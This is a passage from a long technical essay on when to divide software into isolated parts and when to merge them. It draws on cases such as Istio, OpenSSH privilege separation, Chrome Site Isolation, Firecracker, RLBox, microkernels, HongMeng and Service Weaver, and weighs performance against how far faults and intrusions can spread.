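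Ambient mode, announced in 2022, works without sidecars. Solo.io, a company that co-develops Istio, explains in *Ambient Mode Is Promoted to Beta in Istio 1.22* that ambient mode splits the proxy's work in two. One copy of a program called ztunnel runs on each node (a machine in the cluster) and handles basic connections for all the pods there. Separate proxies called waypoints handle work that depends on the content of messages. A company with 1,000 pods on 50 machines would need 50 ztunnels, plus any waypoints, instead of 1,000 sidecars.

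Istio's *Fast, Secure, and Simple* declared ambient mode ready for broad production use in November 2024. According to youngju.dev, it is increasingly the default for new installations in 2026, but sidecars still suit some workloads, and most organisations run both for a year or more while they switch.

Istio's developers had merged control plane programs that shared an operator, a release schedule and nearly the same permissions. In ambient mode, they separated the proxy from the applications, which have their own release schedules, and separated basic connections from reading messages, which takes more computing resources. Applying the same checklist can therefore lead to either merging or dividing, and its items can conflict over a single boundary. A ztunnel is easier to upgrade separately from the applications, but, as Venafi describes, it fetches the certificates for all the pods on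 its machine, so an intruder who took it over could gain access to several services' identities at once.

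## Isolation of faults and intrusions as a reason to stay divided

The blast radius of a failure or intrusion, such as the takeover of a ztunnel, is how much of the system it can damage. Many teams keep physical boundaries between parts of their software to limit that damage, even when merging the parts would make the software faster or cheaper.

Suppose the online shop's catalogue has a bug in the code that resizes product photos. In a monolith, a damaged photo can crash the whole process, including checkouts in progress. If the catalogue is a separate service, only the catalogue stops. An attacker might also craft a photo that makes the faulty code run the attacker's instructions. In a monolith, those instructions can do anything the process can do, such as reading card numbers. In a separate catalogue service, they can alter product descriptions but can't reach the card numbers unless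 the catalogue has permission to read them.

A design can limit the damage from crashes without limiting the damage from break-ins. If the owner runs ten copies of the monolith, one can crash while nine keep working, but a break-in at any copy gives the attacker all the shop's permissions. To contain a break-in, the developers have to give each part fewer permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes this as the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Operating systems usually grant permissions to a whole process, so developers who want two modules to have different permissions have generally had to put them in different processes.

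### Why division alone does not make a system reliable

If a request needs *n* services, each available with probability *a*, and they fail independently, the request succeeds with probability *a*^*n*. With 20 services that are each available 99.9 percent of the time, requests succeed 98.0 percent of the time (0.999^20). Requests then fail for about 14 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single service.

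A monolith would do better if machines and networks cause the failures, because a single program depends on fewer of both. But if each of 20 modules has a bug that keeps its process down 0.1 percent of the time, the monolith is also available only 98.0 percent of the time, because any of the 20 bugs stops the whole program.

Division improves on this only when the callers can continue without an answer. Suppose 4 of the 20 services are essential, and the shop has a fallback for the other 16, such as leaving out recommendations or showing a saved delivery estimate. Customers then get a usable page 99.6 percent of the time (0.999^4), and about 1.6 percent of those pages lack something. Developers have to write and test each fallback, and some steps, such as charging the card, can't have one. They also need to limit how long each call waits, or a slow service can make its callers fail too, which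 engineers call a cascading failure.

### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server accepts messages from strangers but needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything. In older versions, a mistake in the code that reads network messages could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the server into a privileged process, called the monitor, and an unprivileged child process that handles the network traffic. A login with a password works like this:

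1. The monitor starts the child, which switches to an otherwise unused account and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files.
2. The child has to prove the server's identity to the user's computer, which takes a signature made with the server's private key. It sends the data to the monitor, which returns the signature but never the key.
3. The child passes on the user's name and password, and the monitor checks them.
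4. If they are correct, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has this user's permissions and no others.

The monitor accepts each kind of request only at the right stage and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. Without these checks, an intruder who controlled the child could ask the monitor to do the damage.

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. Afterwards, two-thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. If programming errors are spread evenly, two-thirds of new ones would no longer give an intruder those privileges. That estimate is rough, but actual bugs support it. The division would have contained three earlier flaws, including one in an outside compression library that no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It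 also contained two flaws discovered later.

The division added almost no delay. A login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences were within the measurement error. The two processes exchange only a few short messages, whereas Prime Video's tool sent every video frame between its components.

An intruder in the child process can still open network connections, and other machines may accept them if they trust the server's address. The protection depends on the kernel, the operating system's privileged core, to keep the processes apart.

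OpenSSH's developers kept the program divided. An earlier copy of its notes describes privilege separation as on by default, with a setting to control it, and a later copy calls it mandatory.

### Chrome and Site Isolation

Web browsers constantly run untrusted code. Around 2009, several browsers moved the display of web pages into separate renderer processes, each confined by a sandbox that restricts its access to the user's files. This protected the computer but not the websites from one another, because a malicious page could load a victim's webmail in a frame, and both could end up in the same process.

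*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome so that each renderer process handles only one site. Google had planned this as a defence against bugs in the renderer, but the Spectre attacks made it urgent. A modern processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched can stay in its cache, where later reads are faster. Malicious code can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor access data the code isn't allowed to read, then work out the data by timing its own reads. Researchers showed that JavaScript on a web page could read its own process's memory this way, without any bug in the browser.

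Browser makers tried two other defences. They made the clocks available to web pages less precise, but attackers can build their own clocks or magnify the differences in timing. They also changed how the browser compiles JavaScript, which slowed some workloads by up to 15 percent and still missed some variants of the attack. With Site Isolation, Google assumed that a page could read all the memory in its process, and moved other sites' data out of that process. A privileged browser process checks every request from a renderer and withholds most of the sensitive data that the renderer's site should not see. The implementation took almost 450,000 lines of code.

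Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Windows users over two weeks in October 2018:

| Measurement | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until page content appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

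Memory use rose by 9 to 13 percent on average, much less than the number of processes, because each process had less to do. The increase was much larger for some pages. One site that needed ten processes used 89 percent more memory when opened alone. Chrome also offset some of the overhead, since its developers could restore the precise clocks and drop the slower JavaScript compilation. Users also gained fault isolation, because a frame from another site can now crash without crashing the whole page.

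Mozilla followed with Firefox. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze called the operating system's process separation the only way to protect memory against such attacks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

Google has since extended the division. Site isolation has been on by default on desktop computers since Chrome 67, according to *Site Isolation*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Version 77 extended it to renderers that an attacker fully controls, and version 92 isolated browser extensions from one another. The developers expected attackers to keep finding ways in, because five successive versions each had between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs, despite years of work to find them.

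Memory limits how much browsers can isolate sites on phones. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes full isolation only on desktops. On Android devices with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, Chrome gives dedicated processes only to some sites, mainly those where users log in. On devices with less memory, it isolates no sites. Chrome for iOS has no Site Isolation because Apple's browser engine doesn't support it.

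Even on desktops, Chrome merges some processes to save memory. Suppose its soft limit is 100 processes and a user has 50 tabs open at each of two sites. A new tab at either site will share an existing process for that site, but a tab at a third site will get a new process, the 101st. Two tabs from one site may therefore crash together. Chrome's developers accept that risk on desktops to save memory, but they keep different sites in separate processes, however much memory that takes, to protect each site from intruders from the others.

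### Virtual machines for strangers' code

Cloud providers have a similar problem, since they run code from customers who have no reason to trust one another. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a customer who exploits a kernel bug can reach the others. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, and the processor helps enforce the boundary. Virtual machines isolate customers better than containers do, but traditionally start more slowly and use more memory.

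Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) recounts that Amazon chose virtual machines to run its Lambda functions. When customers asked for faster scaling, its engineers kept the isolation that virtual machines provide but reduced its overhead. In 2018 they released Firecracker, a program that creates small virtual machines. It omits support for displays, speakers, USB devices and other hardware that a function never uses, so it needs only 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a common alternative. One server can start 150 of these machines per second and run thousands at once. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026), a summary of the research paper on Firecracker, gives an overhead of about 3 megabytes and a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds for each machine.

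Prime Video's engineers removed boundaries on the same cloud, but those boundaries separated parts that one team had written. If Amazon had merged its customers' functions into one process to save memory, any customer could have read the others' data.

### Boundaries that isolate in name only

Running services as separate processes does little to contain an intruder if the services have the same permissions. If the shop's catalogue and payment services log in to one database with one password, an attacker who breaks into the catalogue can use that password to read the payment records. This weakness may be common, since many practitioners in Nogueira and colleagues' survey had services that shared tables. Istio's developers found that the components of their control plane had nearly equal permissions, and counted this as a reason to merge them.

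Provos and colleagues considered giving OpenSSH a third process to handle encryption after login, so that an attacker exploiting a bug there could not run commands as the user. They decided against it because anyone who has logged in can usually run any command as that user already. The extra process would have protected little while adding copying and coordination. They noted an exception for servers that restrict which commands a user may run.

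Putting too many components in one sandbox can also weaken isolation. Before 2020, Mozilla was exploring a design that put several media libraries that decode sound and pictures into one sandboxed process. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) objected that such a process is only as secure as its weakest library, and that an attacker who breaks in gains the powers of its most capable one. An attacker could enter through a rarely used audio format and then alter JavaScript while a decompression library in the same process unpacked it.

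### Isolation inside one process

Narayan and colleagues wanted a separate sandbox for each library, and often for each website that supplied the content. Site Isolation doesn't separate a library from the page that uses it, so a malicious sound file can exploit a bug in the audio library and take over the whole renderer, along with the site's data.

Splitting a program into more processes would isolate more of its parts, but Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains why this is impractical for small ones. Each process needs a fixed amount of memory, and developers have to rewrite the calling code so that it can wait for replies. Mozilla says nobody would seriously consider giving Firefox's XML parser its own process.

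Narayan and colleagues built RLBox, a tool for safely calling a confined library. One way to confine a library is software-based fault isolation, in which a compiler adds checks that keep the library's code within its own region of memory. This lets the library stay in the same process as the program that calls it. The team compared this with using separate processes. These can wait for a reply either by checking continuously, which is fast but occupies a processor core, or by sleeping until the reply arrives.

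| How Firefox calls the library | Time for an empty call |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 0.02 microseconds |
| Sandbox in the same process | 0.22 microseconds |
| Separate process, checking continuously | 0.47 microseconds |
| Separate process, sleeping | 7.4 microseconds |

With six libraries confined, pages took 3 percent longer to load with sandboxes in the same process and 13 percent longer with separate processes that switched between the two ways of waiting. When the separate processes only slept while waiting, pages took 167 percent longer. The in-process sandboxes used more memory, peaking at 25 percent above normal compared with 18 percent for separate processes, but only while content was loading.

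A confined library can still do harm if the browser trusts what it returns. A hijacked image library, for example, could report a false length and make the browser write outside its own buffer. RLBox therefore marks every value from the library as "tainted". It adds some of the necessary checks itself, and the program won't compile until the developer has added the rest. Converting a library took a little over two days on average.

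For the released version of Firefox, Mozilla uses WebAssembly, a portable code format whose programs can't reach memory outside their own region. Its developers compile a library to WebAssembly, translate the result back into C and compile that with the rest of the browser. They had confined one font library this way by 2020, and with Firefox 95 and 96 they extended the method to five libraries on all platforms. In its 2021 announcement, Mozilla did not mention any process boundary that these sandboxes replaced. The method is practical but has spread slowly. *RLBox sandboxing*, in Firefox's current documentation, lists six sandboxed libraries, none of which is among the six that Narayan and colleagues tested. Mozilla had said that some components are unsuitable because they share too much memory with the browser or are too sensitive to delays.

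Some versions of Firefox also keep this boundary in the source code without enforcing it. On certain processors, or when a developer turns sandboxing off, the same code runs with a "noop sandbox", which passes every call straight to an ordinary library, so the library can again access the whole process.

Developers can instead write the risky code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most of the errors that let attackers overwrite memory. *Memory safety for web fonts* (Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw, 2025) reports that Chrome replaced its font library FreeType with Skrifa, written in Rust, and that the team now spends far less time fixing security bugs. By 2026 Chromium also had Rust libraries for PNG images and JSON data.

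The case for lasting division weakens most when a memory-safe language can replace a process boundary. Chromium's rules forbid complex handling of untrusted data in the main browser process unless the code is in a memory-safe language, so developers who used C++ had to put such work in a separate utility process. Chromium's guide to Rust presents the language as a way to do this work in the privileged main process, without the overhead and complexity of a second one. The guide doesn't list any boundaries that developers have removed, so it is better evidence that Rust avoids the need for new boundaries than that old ones have gone.

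Rust can replace a process boundary whose only purpose was to contain memory errors. But it doesn't reduce a program's permissions, so a logic error in a privileged program can still do as much damage as before. Safe languages and in-process sandboxes don't replace Site Isolation either, because Spectre works without a memory error. Narayan and colleagues excluded such attacks from the protection they claimed for RLBox.

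Browsers also still contain a lot of older code. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that, after working with the red team of the AI company Anthropic, its engineers found and fixed dozens of additional vulnerabilities in Firefox. These fixes leave attackers fewer bugs to exploit, but attackers can also search for bugs with AI, and until a user installs the update that fixes a bug, the sandbox has to limit what attackers can do with it.

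## Microkernels and monolithic kernels

Sandboxed processes and virtual machines rely on the operating system's kernel, which runs in a privileged processor mode where code can use every instruction and reach all memory. Ordinary programs run in user mode, without these powers. Operating system developers can also divide their own code into separate processes, and they have disagreed for decades about how much of it belongs in the kernel.

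In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, the file systems, the network code and the device drivers (which operate disks, screens and other hardware) all run in privileged mode and share one region of memory. A microkernel keeps only a few functions, mainly switching between threads, controlling access to memory and delivering messages. File systems and drivers run outside it as separate processes, called servers. Programmers can also divide a monolithic kernel's code into modules, so the essential difference is that a microkernel system physically separates these parts when they run. A faulty disk driver in Linux can overwrite the file system's data or crash the machine, but in a microkernel system it normally damages only its own process.

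### One file read in each design

When a text editor asks for the first page of a document, a monolithic kernel handles the request roughly like this:

1. The editor makes a system call, which switches the processor to privileged mode and starts the kernel's code.
2. The kernel calls the file system with an ordinary function call.
3. The file system looks for the page in a cache of recently used data.
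4. If the page isn't there, the file system calls the disk driver, and other programs run until the disk signals that it has finished.
5. The kernel copies the page into the editor's memory and returns to user mode.

In a microkernel system, the same request crosses several process boundaries:

1. The editor asks the kernel to deliver a message to the file server.
2. The file server looks in its cache. If it has the page, it sends it back in a second message.
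3. Otherwise, the file server sends a message to the disk driver.
4. When the disk has finished, the kernel turns the disk's signal into a message to the driver.
5. The driver replies to the file server, which replies to the editor.

A read from the cache therefore takes two messages, and a read from the disk takes five. The messages stay on one machine, so each takes far less time than a call over a network, but a busy computer can send tens of thousands of them per second.

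### The argument of 1992

On 29 January 1992, Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, posted a message titled "LINUX is obsolete" to an online group about MINIX, the small operating system he had written for students. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange. Tanenbaum wrote that the debate was over among people who designed operating systems, and that microkernels had won. He said speed had been the only real argument for monolithic kernels, and that measurements of a microkernel called Mach had refuted it. He called Linux "a giant step back into the 1970s" and criticised it for being tied to Intel's processors.

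Linus Torvalds, the student in Helsinki who had begun Linux the year before, conceded much of the theoretical case for microkernels, which he agreed were "nicer". He said he wouldn't have started Linux if the kernel of the free GNU system had been ready. He defended Linux by saying that it already worked and that MINIX was a poor microkernel.

His best technical point was that a monolithic kernel lets one program continue while another waits for the disk, because each program's own thread runs the file system's code. MINIX had a single file server, which had to finish each request before starting the next. Tanenbaum called a multithreaded file system "only a performance hack" that a small PC rarely needed. Users replied that they could do nothing else while MINIX read from a floppy disk. Developers can give a microkernel system's file server several threads, but this takes extra work.

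Theodore Ts'o, another Linux developer, thought the right balance between the two designs depended on the purpose. He pointed to an argument that file systems were mature enough to belong in the kernel, even if other parts did not. Lawrence Foard was already writing code to let some Linux drivers and file systems run as user processes, while leaving network code in the kernel.

As Chen, Miao and colleagues report in *Microkernel Goes General* (2024), Linux came to dominate servers and cloud computing, while microkernels became common in embedded and safety-critical devices, such as modem chips and car systems. Other predictions also had mixed results:

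| Claim in 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tanenbaum: microkernels can be as fast as monolithic kernels | Wrong about complete systems based on Mach, nearly right about a later microkernel |
| Tanenbaum: other processors will gradually replace Intel's line | Right for phones, wrong for most PCs and servers |
| Tanenbaum: widely dispersed programmers will produce anarchy | Wrong, since Linux has grown to about 30 million lines |
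| Torvalds: porting Linux to other processors won't be easy | Developers had ported it to at least three other families by 1997 |
| Torvalds: programs for Linux will need little change to run on GNU's kernel | Largely right, but few people use that kernel |

### Why Mach was slow

A year after the debate, *The Impact of Operating System Structure on Memory System Performance* (Chen and Bershad, 1993) compared two systems on the same model of computer. Ultrix had a monolithic kernel. The other combined Mach 3.0 with one large server that provided the usual Unix functions. Both descended from the same version of Unix and shared much of their code.

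Of 13 test programs, seven ran more slowly on Mach than on Ultrix, five ran faster and one took the same time. But Ultrix made about 1.4 times as many disk requests, for reasons unrelated to the kernel's structure, and this hid some of Mach's overhead. Chen and Bershad therefore excluded idle time and counted instructions and memory stalls, the cycles a processor spends waiting for memory. A program that executes *I* instructions and waits an average of *m* cycles per instruction takes about *I*(1 + *m*) cycles.

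On a benchmark that copies and compiles files, Ultrix executed 870 million instructions with an average of 0.427 stall cycles per instruction, for a total of 1.24 billion cycles. Mach executed 1,198 million instructions with an average of 0.534 stall cycles, for a total of 1.84 billion. Mach therefore needed about 48 percent more processor time, although the whole job took only 13 percent longer.

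Sending messages accounted for only a small part of the system's overhead, so Chen and Bershad expected little benefit from sending them faster. Bershad had already made a similar argument in *The Increasing Irrelevance of IPC Performance for Microkernel-Based Operating Systems* (1992). IPC, or inter-process communication, is the exchange of messages between processes.

### Liedtke's faster kernels

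Jochen Liedtke, at a German national research centre, thought microkernels were slow because of how people had built them. In *Improving IPC by Kernel Design* (1993), he reported that a short message typically took 100 microseconds on a 50-megahertz processor, but only 5 with his own kernel, L3. He had designed the whole kernel to make messages fast. He reported that L3 was 22 times as fast as Mach for 8-byte messages but only three times as fast for 4-kilobyte messages. His design mainly reduced the fixed overhead of each message, and large messages still took time to copy.

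In *On µ-Kernel Construction*, Liedtke (1995) then worked out how much of the delay was unavoidable. On Intel's 486 processor, the instructions for entering and leaving the kernel took 107 cycles. A minimal call to Mach took 900, so about 800 cycles came from Mach's own code.

| On a 486 at 50 megahertz | Mach | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal call to the kernel | 900 cycles | 123 to 180 cycles |
| One short message | 5,750 cycles | 250 cycles |
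| Two messages, as in a read from the cache | 230 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| Five messages, as in a read from the disk | 575 microseconds | 25 microseconds |

The last row multiplies the time for one message by five. If the disk takes 10 milliseconds, Mach's messages add almost 6 percent and L3's add 0.25 percent. A cached read may need only a few microseconds of other work, so even L3's messages can take longer than that work.

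Liedtke also reanalysed Chen and Bershad's figures and found that nearly all of Mach's additional stalls came from system code and data missing from the processor's cache. He argued that the Unix server probably behaved much like the corresponding parts of Ultrix, so Mach itself must have been filling the cache. His own rival kernel, L3, used less than one kilobyte of the cache for a short message. He had reached his conclusion about Mach by elimination, but anyone could test it by running a complete operating system on a small microkernel.

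Liedtke achieved this speed by giving up portability. Tanenbaum had recommended kernels that were both small and easy to move between processors, but Liedtke argued that a fast microkernel has to exploit the details of each processor. Even moving his kernel from the 486 to its compatible successor, the Pentium, required changing the algorithms in about half of its modules.

Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues did the test with L4, Liedtke's next kernel, in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (1997). They ran almost all of Linux as one user-mode server, and a modified library turned each program's system calls into messages to that server. They did not change the processor-independent part of Linux, which included the file systems and most driver code.

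L4Linux reached a maximum throughput only 5 percent below that of ordinary Linux. The penalty was roughly 35 percent for MkLinux, which ran Linux on a kernel derived from Mach, and roughly 25 percent when its developers moved the Linux server back into the kernel's memory. L4Linux was therefore faster than even this version of MkLinux, although it kept its Linux server outside the kernel's memory.

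Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) called Liedtke's improvement in message speed "quite remarkable". L4Linux kept the file systems, network code and drivers together in one server, so an ordinary system call needed only one message each way. The experiment therefore did not show that a finely divided operating system would be equally fast. A faulty driver could also still bring down the whole of Linux.

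### Windows moves graphics into the kernel

In the first versions of Windows NT, a separate user-mode process handled windows and drawing, so programs sent it messages whenever they changed the screen. Microsoft reduced this messaging overhead in Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, by moving the window manager, drawing code and graphics drivers into the kernel to make graphics faster and save memory.

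Microsoft argued that the old boundary had provided little protection from crashes, because Windows couldn't continue if the graphics process failed. But the change made break-ins more serious, because an attacker who exploited a bug in the graphics code now gained the kernel's powers. Chrome's developers later blocked the browser's renderer processes from calling this part of the kernel, and in Windows 10 Microsoft moved font parsing back out of the kernel into a restricted process.

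Tanenbaum listed Windows NT as a microkernel before its release, but Chen and colleagues classify it as a hybrid, along with Apple's XNU, which is built around Mach. Both have a small core, but their other services also run in privileged mode, where a faulty one can corrupt the whole system.

### Moving code out for safety

Researchers can check a small kernel much more thoroughly than a large one. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, a later member of the L4 family with about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. A computer checked each step. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. It does not cover drivers or file systems, but it gives good reason to expect that a faulty one can reach only what the kernel permits.

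Other developers have not been able to apply this method fully. Chen and colleagues, who built a larger microkernel at Huawei, found complete proofs unsustainable because their code grew so fast. Instead, they formally specified the design of critical parts and relied on automated checks.

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities and judged how each would have affected a system built on a microkernel. By their count, 96 percent would no longer have been critical, and a verified microkernel such as seL4 would have eliminated 40 percent altogether. These are judgements about a hypothetical system, and Heiser helped create seL4. Chen and colleagues provide similar evidence, attributing 90 percent of 1,000 Linux vulnerabilities from four years to modules such as file systems and drivers, which make up about 80 percent of the code.

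Apple began moving other companies' code out of its kernel in 2019, when it introduced interfaces that let drivers and security products run as ordinary processes. A year later, macOS stopped loading kernel extensions by default if they used interfaces Apple had replaced. On Macs with Apple's own processors, users could still allow such extensions by lowering the computer's security setting.

Windows still allowed security companies to install drivers in its kernel, where the drivers could observe the whole system from early in start-up and were hard for malware to switch off. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file. The company's driver tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and the invalid access crashed Windows. The same mistake in a user-mode process would normally have stopped only that process. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million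 machines crashed. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to delete the file by hand.

CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by sending the file to a few machines first. The outage is therefore evidence against both releasing an update everywhere at once and running such code in the kernel. It did not test Apple's design, because the faulty file went only to Windows machines.

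In November 2024, Microsoft announced it would help security companies build products that run outside the kernel. In June 2025, it said selected companies would receive a private preview of the platform for these products in July. The announcement did not require them to give up their kernel drivers. A product outside the kernel needs Windows to report events to it. If the product has to approve an action, such as opening a file, the program attempting the action must wait for its answer. Microsoft also has to protect the product's process from malware that tries to stop it.

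Some developers use a programming language to create the boundary instead. Asterinas, described in an article published by USENIX, is a kernel written in Rust that can run Linux programs. Its developers use Rust's checks to keep most of the kernel from corrupting memory, and try to minimise the part that these checks rely on. The kernel's parts can then share memory and call each other directly. As with Chrome's Rust libraries, this limits memory errors but does not by itself prevent every kind of crash.

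### HongMeng merges some parts again

Huawei's HongMeng kernel, described by Chen and colleagues, runs on tens of millions of routers, cars and phones. The developers first ran every service in its own user-mode process. This worked for routers, which sent about 600 messages per second, but phones sent an average of 41,000.

The worst delays came from the memory manager and the file system, which constantly depended on each other. A program can ask the system to make a file appear as part of the program's memory. When the program first touches a page of that file, the memory manager has to get the page from the file system. The two services also kept separate records of which pages were in memory and had to keep them consistent.

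On phones, the developers merged these two services:

| Arrangement | Processor cycles to fetch a missing page |
|---|---|
| Separate services | 7,092 |
| Merged, each part with its own records | 5,290 |
| Merged, with shared records | 3,785 |
| Linux | 3,432 |

Replacing messages with function calls saved 1,802 cycles, and sharing the records saved another 1,505. Faster messages alone could not have achieved the second saving, almost half of the total, because it came from no longer keeping the same information twice. The merger also cut the two services' memory use from 190 to 120 megabytes. But a fault or break-in in the file system can now spread to the memory manager, which can reach every application's memory.

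The developers put one small layer, which translates Linux system calls, directly in the kernel with no isolation. Several trusted services that need speed run in privileged mode, but hardware features keep them out of one another's memory. This arrangement halved the time for a message and its reply, compared with running the services as separate user-mode processes. The developers allow no outside code in this group, because the protection is weaker than that of separate processes.

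Drivers were the hardest case because phones and cars needed more than 700 of them. Rewriting them would have taken an estimated 5,000 person-years, so the developers ran existing Linux drivers in user-mode processes. For the phone's storage, they rewrote only the code that transfers data and moved it to the faster group, leaving start-up and error handling outside. This split raised throughput by 140 percent for small transfers.

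HongMeng also avoids some messages without moving the memory manager into the kernel. When a program needs a fresh page of memory, the kernel would normally have to send the memory manager a message to find out which page to use. In HongMeng, the memory manager gives the kernel a stock of pages in advance and updates its own records later. On one of the phone's slower processor cores, the time to supply a page for reading fell from 1,851 nanoseconds to 456, compared with 551 for Linux.

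With these changes, the 30 most popular apps in Huawei's test started 17 percent faster on average than on an optimised version of Linux. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to their own scheduling methods, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the kernel's structure alone. Some operations remained much slower, such as creating a new process, which took 1,280 microseconds in a basic test, against 323 on Linux.

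In cars, and in the protected part of phones that handles sensitive data, Huawei keeps all the services in separate processes. If a driver in that protected part fails, the system can restart it within hundreds of milliseconds without restarting the phone. The same code base thus supports different boundaries for different devices, and the developers decide separately for each service whether to isolate it. A slow boundary can sometimes be made fast enough without merging the parts it separates, as with HongMeng's stock of pages and Liedtke's faster messages.

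## Modular monoliths: dividing the code without dividing the running system

Like HongMeng's developers, application developers can treat how to divide their code and where to run it as separate decisions. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how programmers should choose a program's modules, and his answer does not specify where the modules run.

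His example was a small indexing program. It takes lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. From "cats chase mice" it also makes "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a line by looking up any of its words.

Parnas expected most programmers to turn each processing step into a module: one to read the lines, one to make the shifts, one to sort them and one to print them. These modules all work on the same tables, which pack four characters into each unit of memory, so changing the packing means changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one decision that is likely to change. One module stores the lines, and the others can get a character only by calling its functions, so a new packing affects that module alone. The programmers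 can also start work sooner, because they only have to agree on functions and their parameters, not on the detailed layout of shared tables.

Parnas pointed out that the two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program. They differ for the people who read and change the code. He also saw that his version would make many more calls between modules, and would be slower if each were an ordinary procedure call. He therefore wanted a tool that let programmers write every call the same way and then used the most efficient implementation for each, even if the module boundaries became hard to see in the final code.

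### How Service Weaver decides where code runs

Google's Service Weaver did for remote calls roughly what Parnas wanted for procedure calls. In the design by Ghemawat and colleagues, the online shop would work like this:

1. The developers write the shop's components and their interfaces as one program in the language Go.
2. A code generator finds all the components in the source code. For each function in an interface, it writes the code that would pack the arguments, send them to another process and unpack them there. The compiler combines this with the developers' code in one program file.
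3. Service Weaver starts copies of that file on the available machines. Each copy contains a small supervisor, which asks a central manager which components to run. One copy may run only the catalogue, and another both the basket and payment.
4. When payment asks for a customer's total and the basket runs in another process, the generated code sends a message directly to that process, without involving the manager.
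5. The manager collects measurements of load and health and changes the number of copies of each component. It can also put two components that exchange many messages into one process.

To release a new version, the manager starts it beside the old one and gradually shifts visitors to it. Each request stays within one version. Both versions still use the same database, and Ghemawat and colleagues left open how to find conflicts in it before a release.

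### From 78 processor cores to 9

Ghemawat and colleagues also rewrote the Online Boutique's eleven microservices in Go as a baseline for their Service Weaver version. Each version received 10,000 requests per second and could add copies automatically.

| Version of the boutique | Average number of cores | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven microservices using gRPC | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven components in separate processes | 28 | 2.66 ms |
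| Eleven components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The first two versions have the same physical boundaries, so merging components did not cause the drop from 78 cores to 28. Most of the drop came from messages that took less work to process. Microservices that teams release separately need a message format that other versions can read, so their messages include field numbers and type information. In Service Weaver, the sender and receiver always run the same version, so the order of the fields is fixed and a message can contain just the values. The prototype also used a simpler protocol to send them. In the third version, components send no messages to each other.

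More efficient messages saved 50 of the 69 cores, and the merge saved the other 19. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because merging the original microservices first would have removed their messages too, whatever the format. The middle row shows how much a team can save while keeping every process boundary, as long as it releases all the parts together. Some of the overhead that seems to come from running separate processes therefore comes from releasing them separately.

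On the blog Muratbuffalo, a reviewer of Ghemawat and colleagues' paper objected to the baseline. The boutique has only about 10,000 lines of code, and the reviewer doubted that it needed eleven services or any distribution at all. The objection is fair because the boutique's services do little work per call, so overhead makes up an unusually large part of the total. Few real applications are likely to shrink from 78 cores to 9. The reviewer also asked how far a failure would spread when components share a process. A reader replied that developers can keep a component separate, but they then lose the saving from merging it.

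Ghemawat and colleagues conceded that one program may not be enough when an application outgrows a single team or its parts need different release schedules. In *Service Weaver*, Johnson, Kharel and colleagues (2024) also noted that the framework supported only Go and left resilience and security to the developers.

Google put Service Weaver into maintenance mode on 5 December 2024, 21 months after announcing it, and planned to archive the code in June 2025. According to the notice in the project's repository, few people used it directly because they would have had to rewrite large parts of their existing applications. That reason doesn't conflict with the measurements, but the companies that could save the most already had many services and also had the most to rewrite.

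### One banking platform in two editions

The core-banking platform that Fagbola describes avoided most of this rewriting. Its developers gave each existing service a small piece of code that a shared host program calls at start-up. They had a financial reason to merge the services, because Amazon's container service charges for reserved capacity, and in a small installation nearly all the capacity of the nine units was idle.

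In October 2026, Fagbola published a comparison of the two editions.

| | Nine units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved processor capacity | 2.25 cores | 2.0 cores |
| Reads per second with 32 clients | 167 | 379 |
| Time within which 95% of those reads finished | 789 ms | 135 ms |
| Peak memory | 2.02 GB | 0.97 GB |
| Estimated monthly cost at current sizes | $81.09 | $72.08 |
| Estimated monthly cost at sizes that fit the measured load | $82.72 | $63.07 |

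The merged edition handled 2.3 times as many reads, used less than half the memory and cost an estimated 11 to 24 percent less. The cost estimates use Amazon's list prices and leave out the databases, the load balancer and the gateway in front of the services.

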